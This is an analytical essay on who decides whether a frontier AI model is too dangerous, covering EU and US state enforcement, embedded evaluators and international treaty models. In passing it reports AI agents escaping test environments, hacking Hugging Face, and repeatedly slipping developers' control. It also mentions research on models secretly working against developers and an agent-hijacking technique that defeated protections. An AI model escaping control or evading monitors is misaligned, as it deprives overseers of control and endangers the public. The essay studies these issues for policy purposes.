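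Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A regulator that relies on companies' reports will miss any incident that the companies miss. In July the Commission had seemed better informed, since both companies had briefed its officials before the first incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

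In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen said that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations could follow. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups urged the EU to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs staff who can check those declarations.

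The Commission may also find that the law does not cover the incidents it is asking about. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and an escape from a test environment seems to qualify. The Commission could answer that only one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and that a developer's duties for a released model continue during testing. That answer would not apply to an incident involving only unreleased models, which may be a company's most dangerous.

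The Commission also has its own interests. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump said that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. Almost all the companies that the AI Office would have to rule against are American. Deciding centrally whether a threshold has been met removes the developer's bias, but the Commission might still prefer to wrongly find that it has not been met rather than face a trade war.

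### What a compute threshold can and cannot measure

The Californian company's compute figure has a correct value, which an outsider can check. If the company uses 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% of their top speed, its training run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP will take about 53 days. An inspector with the chip logs or electricity bills could tell whether the compute figure is roughly right. The open letter calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify compute, so for now the Commission probably depends on the company's own calculation.

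A fixed threshold loses its value as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every T years, the amount needed after t years is:

compute needed = (compute needed today) × 2^(−t ÷ T)

If T is one year, so that the compute needed for a given ability halves annually, an ability that now takes 10^25 FLOP will take 1.25 × 10^24 after three years, an eighth as much. This rate is only an illustration, but any steady improvement has the same effect. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took less than half the compute that triggers the European presumption.

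Training compute also doesn't measure capability gained after training, such as when a developer lets a finished model work longer on each problem or gives it better tools. Conversely, a mediocre model can meet the 10^25 FLOP threshold if its developer trains it inefficiently.

Under the AI Act, the developer of a mediocre model above the threshold can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate an efficient model below it. The Commission can also change the threshold itself. Designation works less well than rebuttal because the Commission has to find the model and build the case itself, and the developer has no reason to help. A developer whose model is above the threshold must come forward and has every reason to present evidence that the model is harmless. As methods improve, more of the capable models will fall below the threshold, so the Commission will have to find more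 of them itself.

Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models but also many harmless ones. Including harmless models does little damage if exceeding the threshold only obliges a company to notify the Commission and run tests. The damage could be far greater under MIRI's draft treaty, where exceeding a compute limit could help to justify a military attack. A crude measure is therefore more acceptable as a reason to examine a model than as proof that the model is dangerous.

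### American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law on frontier AI developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

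California does not set those thresholds. A company that promises little therefore has little to comply with, and a stricter framework increases its exposure to penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does make it harder for a company to break a promise quietly. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and a judge, rather than the company, would then decide what the framework means in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

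The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The developer would have judged the risk first, but a court could have held that judgement to an objective standard, much as a tribunal can under the own-risk rule. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. From January 2027, developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new state office will oversee the developers.

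| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the facts | The developer, though the AI Office can run its own tests | The developer | The developer, which reports to a state office |
| Who first decides whether a model is too dangerous | The developer | The developer, using its own thresholds | The developer, using its own thresholds |
| Who can disagree with effect | The Commission, subject to review by the EU's courts | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, if the Attorney General sues |

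Illinois's SB 315 gives outside auditors a role in fact-finding by requiring annual audits from 2028. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its framework can discover that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, but this comparison doesn't show whether the company set the threshold in the right place. Because a developer may release several models between audits, the auditor will mostly examine decisions that can no longer be reversed.

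Two California measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the assessors. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General license private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate a defence in injury lawsuits. A private organisation's judgement of whether the risk was acceptable would then have had legal effect. AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register in which auditors of AI systems would enrol and through which people could report auditors' misconduct.

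The first major test of a Californian court's role came under older laws, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He alleged that the company had broken the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself counted more than 80 times when it lost control of its agents during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major laboratory had identified.

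Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But he also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, a judge could decide which safeguards OpenAI needs before it tests a model. No court has yet ruled on the claims, and by the time one does, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved.

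### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic moved first. On 15 October it announced that six people from METR had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

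| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge the redactions publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Similar to the second level |

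METR's terms are the best of these, because Anthropic cannot veto its findings. But METR can only publish its opinion, so if it concludes that a model has crossed a threshold and Anthropic's leadership disagrees, the company does not have to add any safeguards.

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it reviewed the section of the company's February risk report on AI systems automating research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey because the small sample and broad questions provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence the public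 could not see, and that METR had seen only some of this evidence, through other work with the company.

This was a real check, since readers learned that a competent outsider found the argument weak, but it came three months after the report. METR's list of publications dates its review of the same section of the August report to 5 November. OpenAI took less than four weeks to decide to release GPT-6 Astra, so a review on that timetable would have come too late to influence the decision.

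OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic:

- Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. A wider study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on an agreement about its scope.
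- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire studies what goes on inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall well short of the promise that Altman made in September. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages on Slack, they can talk only to certain employees, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This criticism is fair. A team that studies one training run can find a dangerous model, but it will not discover that a manager overruled the staff who wanted to delay a release.

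The publication rules are also stricter. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo that the company skipped a test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not know what information was missing.

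Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report posted on Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed that account, but even if OpenAI is right, employees who see a colleague dismissed after speaking to an evaluator have a reason to say less.

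### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That business gives Accenture a financial reason not to upset Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a laboratory should evaluate it. Non-profits with their own funding are in a better position. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which makes it easier for METR to publish findings that Anthropic dislikes.

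The White House Accord, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, leaves these questions open. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by CNBC. The Accord is voluntary, and a company would not break the law by ignoring an auditor's finding. OpenAI presented its November agreements partly as a way to keep its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company therefore signed a general promise and then negotiated its practical meaning with the assessors it had chosen.

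Government institutes are more independent in one respect, because they do not depend on AI companies for their income. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's staff at first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past the product's protections in about half of their attempts. A tester who stopped at the first conclusion could have wrongly reported that the product was safe.

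These institutes can offer skills and secret information that a company lacks, but under a voluntary agreement their findings do not bind the company, and the company can stop cooperating. OpenAI writes that independent evaluations "supplement" its own under its Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, likewise describes outside assessments as a complement to a developer's own, and would let developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to give useful results. That flexibility is sensible for a company that wants to learn about its model, but less suitable for checking the company, because the assessor sees only what is ready at the time the developer chooses.

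### Licensed private assessors

A government could go further and require a certificate from a licensed private assessor before a developer releases a model. The main argument is that governments have few people who can test frontier models, while private organisations can pay more and hire faster. Several assessors could also try different methods, and one might find a danger that another missed. Unlike an embedded evaluator today, a licensed assessor could stop a release by refusing the certificate. The state could withdraw a careless assessor's licence.

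But if developers choose and pay the assessors, assessors that refuse certificates will lose customers. A developer might also ask several assessors and use the most favourable answer. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with the developer selecting the actor that makes the mistake. Suppose a developer with a dangerous model needs approval from only one of five independent assessors, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly calling the model safe. The developer then has a 58% chance of getting a certificate.

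*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays the auditor. It was run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

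For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment shows that private auditors can report honestly when the audited company does not control their income, but it cannot show how much each change contributed because the researchers made several together.

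A state could copy much of the Gujarat scheme by charging every frontier developer a levy, paying assessors from the proceeds and assigning an assessor to each model. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can test frontier models, and many of their staff have worked with the same few companies.

Repeat measurements would also be less conclusive for AI models than for pollution, where an inspector can learn the true level by putting a second probe in a chimney. A second team testing a model might miss a dangerous ability for the same reason as the first, so two reports that a model is safe do not prove that it is. But if the second team gets the model to do something the first team said it could not do, the first report was wrong. A regulator could use such cases to compare how often different assessors miss dangerous abilities, provided that developers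 give both teams the same access.

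## Rules for dividing a determination among several bodies

In Gujarat, the auditor measured the smoke and the regulator decided how to respond. Some international institutions also divide a determination, so that neither an interested state nor a single council controls all of it. They separate finding the facts from deciding the consequences, choose in advance what happens if a council cannot agree, let one official decide after hearing experts, or grant permission that expires. Rules could also require more deciders for irreversible steps.

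### Inspectors, a board and the Security Council

The IAEA's system for checking nuclear programmes has three stages:

1. Inspectors visit a country, and the agency's Director General reports what they found and what they could not verify.
2. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, decides by majority whether the country has failed to comply with its inspection duties. No state has a veto.
3. The Board reports the failure to the Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions.

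In May 2025 the Director General reported on uranium particles that inspectors had found at undeclared locations in Iran. He concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, which had belonged to a secret programme that ended in the early 2000s. He could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stocks or kept it hidden.

On 12 June, the Board drew the legal conclusion that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance, in a resolution published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Nineteen members voted in favour, China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and eleven abstained, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China or Russia could have vetoed such a finding in the Security Council.

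The Board also found that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Under Iran's inspection agreement, that is a ground for referring the matter to the Security Council, so a state cannot protect itself by hiding evidence. A rule that requires safeguards whenever an AI developer cannot rule out a danger has a similar effect.

The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but sets no deadline. The Board postponed the report and expressed support for the ongoing talks between Iran and the United States. DW reported that Iran responded to the Board's resolution by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow. Israel attacked the next day. The inspectors and the Board had kept to their own tasks, but neither could stop a state from separately determining that it was acting in self-defence.

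*IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that another Board resolution in November 2025 led Iran to cancel an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites. In June 2026 the Board wrote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had still not remedied its non-compliance, and again postponed reporting Iran. On 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the original finding, the Board voted to report Iran, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions.

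The delay may not have been a mistake, since a threat to report a country loses some of its force once the Board carries it out. But the Security Council was unlikely to do much in either year. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, who called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block Western pressure.

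The same rules had produced a different outcome twenty years earlier, before relations among the permanent members changed. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused, as Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recalls. Russia and China voted for those sanctions.

Requiring three bodies to agree reduces false positives and adds false negatives. As an invented example, suppose inspectors detect 90% of real violations, the Board confirms 80% of those, and the Council acts on half of the confirmed cases. The system then responds to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%, of real violations. If the three bodies accept false accusations 10%, 20% and 50% of the time, respectively, a falsely accused state has a 1% chance of facing sanctions.

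Iran disputes that the inspectors supply neutral facts. According to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'*, its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that the United States and Israel had bombed the sites, prevented normal inspections and then used the lack of inspections against Iran. This is a fair objection to blaming Iran for everything the agency could not verify after the strikes, although Iran also withheld reports on its nuclear material that did not depend on access to the bombed sites. The objection does not answer the June 2025 finding, which came before the strikes and concerned earlier conduct.

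### Inspections that go ahead unless a council objects

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council, on which 41 states sit, does not have to approve it. Suppose Canada suspects a factory in Brazil. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, which is Article IX of the treaty, sets out the procedure:

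1. Canada sends its request and the information behind it to the Council and the OPCW's Director-General.
2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete, chooses the inspectors and tells Brazil at least 12 hours before they arrive.
3. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and only if three-quarters of all its members agree.
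4. If the Council does not stop it, the inspection goes ahead. The Council later reviews whether Brazil broke the treaty and whether Canada abused its right. If Canada did, the Council considers making it bear some of the cost.

Stopping the inspection requires three-quarters of the 41 members, or 31 votes. Canada and Brazil may not take part in the decision, so if both have seats, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them do not vote. This goes further than the League of Nations amendment that would have disregarded the votes of the parties to a dispute, because here undecided members who do not vote also help the accuser.

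Scher and colleagues cite this procedure as the model for inspections in MIRI's draft agreement, but they reverse the default. Under the draft, both the United States and China must consent to an inspection, so it does not take place if either is undecided. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, whereas under the Convention the Director-General chooses them. The draft does not require any country to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

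Suppose the evidence about a warehouse is good but incomplete, and the council is evenly split. A chemical inspection would go ahead, but an AI inspection would not. The Convention's rule allows more mistaken inspections, but these cause an innocent party little more than a few days' inconvenience and some worry about trade secrets. A mistaken refusal to inspect could leave a weapons programme running.

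The Convention's procedure seems better designed, but no member has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, and Cuba accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

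The voting rule makes an inspection hard to stop once a government has requested it, but doesn't make requesting one easier. The OPCW's own staff cannot make the request, as its Director-General reminded the Council in October 2025: "The Secretariat cannot initiate any investigation." A government has to accuse another openly, and the Convention leaves the accusing government to weigh the political consequences, as UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, points out.

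The accuser also has to supply information, which may endanger a spy. The inspectors may then find nothing. The inspected state is allowed to protect sensitive installations. It also has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach its border before it must let them inside the site, which may be long enough to move a small stock of chemicals. An inspection that found nothing would strengthen a guilty government by appearing to clear it. The accused could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own chemical plants or military laboratories.

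Governments can get some of the same facts in less confrontational ways, by asking another member for clarification or by inviting the OPCW onto their own territory, as Britain did after the 2018 poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury. In Syria, the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission with the government's agreement. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discusses the formal procedure after the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people. The fact-finding mission reached the site two weeks later.

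The longer the procedure goes unused, the harder it becomes to request an inspection, because the first government to do so will seem to be taking an extraordinary step. Disuse has also left practical gaps. The OPCW reports that by May 2025, 51 members had not named the airports or border posts where inspectors could enter, and 20 had given no usable answer about visas. A default rule is therefore useful only if someone is willing to start the procedure. An AI treaty could let its technical staff request inspections or choose some sites at random, so that an inspection would not amount to an accusation by a rival.

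### One official who must hear experts

WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency. He must first consider the affected country's information, the scientific evidence, the risk of spread and the advice of an Emergency Committee, but he does not have to follow the committee's advice. Because he alone decides, a divided committee cannot cause deadlock.

In July 2022 the committee on mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, leaned against declaring an emergency by nine members to six. By then 75 countries and territories had reported more than 16,000 cases, but only five deaths. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway, which majority rule would have prevented that day. He argued that the disease was spreading in new ways that scientists understood too little. Nobody can say with confidence whether he was right, because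 the outbreak later declined and vaccines, changed behaviour and immunity all contributed.

Critics have more often complained that declarations came too late. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that it was out of control. WHO declared an emergency only on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. In 2015, an outside panel led by Barbara Stocking found the delay unjustifiable and attributed it partly to WHO's reluctance to challenge governments and concern about the effects on trade and travel.

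A second large Ebola outbreak began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. At its first three meetings, the committee advised against declaring an emergency, partly because the disease had not spread far abroad. It changed its advice at its fourth meeting, in July 2019, and WHO declared an emergency the same day. By then more than 1,600 people had died.

The committee on the new coronavirus was split when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020. Tedros waited until it met again on 30 January to declare an emergency. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that he could have declared one a week earlier. It also found that many governments did little in February. An earlier declaration would have given those governments another week's warning, but they might not have used it.

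Critics have also complained of false positives. WHO declared an emergency over swine flu in April 2009 and a pandemic in June, and European politicians later accused it of exaggerating a fairly mild disease under the influence of drug companies. A review committee found no evidence of such influence but criticised WHO for keeping the names of its expert advisers secret, which had made the accusation hard to answer.

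Stocking's panel had recommended an intermediate level of alert, below a full emergency, so that WHO could warn the world before it was sure that the higher threshold had been met. In 2024 member states considered an early alert while amending the Regulations, but dropped it. They instead added a level above the full emergency, called a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a disease must have spread widely, overwhelmed health systems and disrupted societies, or be at high risk of doing so, and it must require a much stronger coordinated response.

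The amendments came into force for most members in September 2025, though the United States had rejected them. They may make the worst outbreaks harder to ignore, but they do little about late declarations, because an outbreak must meet the test for an ordinary emergency before it can become a pandemic emergency. An intermediate alert would have addressed late declarations more directly. In May 2026 Tedros declared an Ebola emergency before the committee had met, which showed that he could also act faster under the existing rules.

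Giving the decision to one official avoids the unilateralist's curse, since only that person's error can cause action. It also makes the outcome depend on that person's judgement and incentives. WHO's Director-General is chosen by the member states and needs the affected government to let his staff in, which gives him a reason to avoid offending it. The expert committee that advises him counteracts this incentive only if it publishes its reasons, because outsiders can then see when he has departed from its advice and ask him why.

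### Permission that runs out

The disputes over Iraq and Libya arose partly because the Security Council authorised force without saying when the authority would end. The Dutch lawyer Niels Blokker argued in 2000 that the Council may let states use force on its behalf but must keep overall control. He showed that after the broad authorisation against Iraq in 1990, Council members pressed for narrower ones, with a defined purpose, regular reports and often an end date.

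Lobel and Ratner had drawn similar conclusions in 1999. They argued that the Council should authorise force explicitly and state its aims, that unclear authorisations should be interpreted narrowly, and that the authority to use force should end with a permanent ceasefire unless the Council expressly extended it. On that view, the United States and Britain could not have relied in 2003 on an authorisation from 1990.

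If an operation has no end date, a permanent member can keep it going by vetoing every attempt to stop it. Any of three permanent members could have done this over Libya. The American lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993. An end date means that the operation's supporters must win a new vote to continue it.

The design has worked fairly well in Bosnia. Since the war there ended in 1995, the Council has authorised NATO and then European Union troops to enforce the peace agreement for limited periods, usually a year, and has repeatedly renewed the authority. But opponents can demand concessions in return for renewal. In 2021 Russia allowed it only after the other members removed references from the resolution to the High Representative, the foreign official who supervises the agreement and whose authority Russia disputed.

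A similar clause for humanitarian aid worked much worse. In 2014 the Council allowed the UN to bring aid into Syria through four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent, at first for 180 days. Russia and China used the later renewals to reduce the four crossings to one. In July 2023 Russia vetoed a nine-month extension that thirteen members supported, and the authorisation lapsed even though nobody had determined that Syrians no longer needed the aid.

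The risk grows with the number of renewals. If an operation that ought to continue has a 90% chance of surviving each annual vote, and the votes are independent, its chance of surviving ten votes is 0.9^10, or 35%. Voting less often would reduce this risk but would also let a mistaken operation continue for longer.

Reports help the Council decide whether to renew, but they usually come from the states whose conduct the Council is supposed to control. A commander can report every flight accurately without mentioning that the purpose of the operation has changed. Independent monitors would be more useful, though they too need a mandate that a permanent member can veto. In March 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution to renew the mandate of the experts who monitored the sanctions on North Korea.

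End dates also restrain only actions that take time. They make no difference to a state that destroys a data centre in one night.

### More deciders for steps that nobody can undo

The decision has to come before such an attack. But getting several governments to agree takes time, and the suspected project may continue while they talk. One way to reduce this problem is to let one party take a short, reversible step alone, but require several to agree before anyone takes a permanent one.

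American federal courts have used this arrangement. In 1908, in a case about Minnesota's railway rates, the Supreme Court confirmed that a federal judge could stop a state official from enforcing an unconstitutional law. Many people objected that one judge could now suspend a law that a whole legislature had passed. In 1910 Congress required three judges to hear requests to suspend a state law, but let a single judge issue a temporary order to prevent irreparable damage until the three could decide.

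The arrangement protected people who could not wait and made it harder for one hostile judge to suspend a law for long. But it took up a lot of judges' time, and losing parties could appeal directly to the Supreme Court. In 1976 Congress limited the requirement mainly to disputes over electoral districts, where the rule about temporary orders still applies.

MIRI's November 2025 agreement has a similar design, though not for the use of force. The Director-General of its technical body may tighten the limits on training immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lasts only thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. The technical body can also pause a training run that shows worrying abilities, while starting a run above the lower monitoring limit requires American and Chinese inspectors to agree. Making pausing easier than starting is sensible because a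 developer can save a half-trained model and resume later, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a finished model that has leaked.

Under the thirty-day rule, a developer that expects the Council to deadlock can avoid a lower limit by waiting, a weakness that a temporary court order does not share. Suppose a new method makes training ten times as efficient, and the Director-General lowers the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. If China and the United States disagree about the change, the old limit returns after thirty days. The Council could prevent this by keeping the lower limit in force until both members agree to raise it, but each country would then have to accept restrictions it had never approved.

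No known published proposal applies the design to attacks on AI projects, so the following rule is only an illustration. Any one of five governments may interrupt the power to a suspected data centre for fourteen days, once per site, and must immediately request an inspection. Destroying the site requires three of the five governments to agree after seeing the inspectors' report.

Under the earlier assumptions about five independent governments, a harmless site has a 58% chance of a mistaken interruption but only a 3% chance that a majority will support destroying it. If destruction does 100 units of harm and an interruption does two, the expected harm is about 0.58 × 2 + 0.03 × 100, or 4 units. If any one government could destroy the site, the expected harm would be 58 units. The inspection should reduce the 4 units further, since the governments would be voting with better evidence.

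Without the limit of one interruption per site, five governments could take turns and keep a harmless data centre offline for seventy days. The rule would also need to define "reversible", because a power cut can damage equipment or endanger a hospital on the same line, and hackers who can switch off a data centre may leave themselves a way back in. Even a harmless interruption could provoke a nuclear power that mistook it for the start of a larger attack.

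A government may also abuse the temporary interruption to set a rival back two weeks while losing little itself. The rule should therefore require it to pay compensation if inspectors find nothing, whether or not it acted in bad faith, which would be hard to prove. If the suspected state refuses the inspection, the other governments should be able to extend the interruption by majority vote. Otherwise the state could refuse and wait out the fourteen days.

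### The designs compared

| Design | Speed | False positives | False negatives | Exposure to deadlock | Need for secret evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts from consequences (IAEA) | Slow; almost fifteen months from finding to referral in Iran's case | Few, because several bodies must agree | Many, because any stage can stall | Low at the Board, high at the Security Council | Moderate; inspectors can check a tip and replace it with their own findings |
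| Go ahead unless a large majority objects (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Fast once a state asks; the Council has 12 hours to object | More needless inspections, but each does little harm | Many in practice, because no state has asked | Very low; a divided council lets the inspection proceed | Moderate; the accuser must give information with its request |
| One official decides after expert advice (WHO) | Potentially days, though some declarations took months | Depend heavily on one person | Several late declarations | None over the declaration itself | Usually low; the main need is for honest data from the affected country |
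| Reports, end dates and renewal (Security Council authorisations) | Slow to start, because the Council must agree first | Mistakes end sooner, unless the action is over in a day | A lapse can end an action that is still needed | High at the start and at every renewal | High if renewal depends on new intelligence |
| One party for a short step, several for a permanent one (illustration) | Fast for the short step, slower for the permanent one | Many short ones, few permanent ones | Few if the short step lasts until the vote | Low at first, higher for the permanent step | Low at first; an inspection may supply evidence for the vote |
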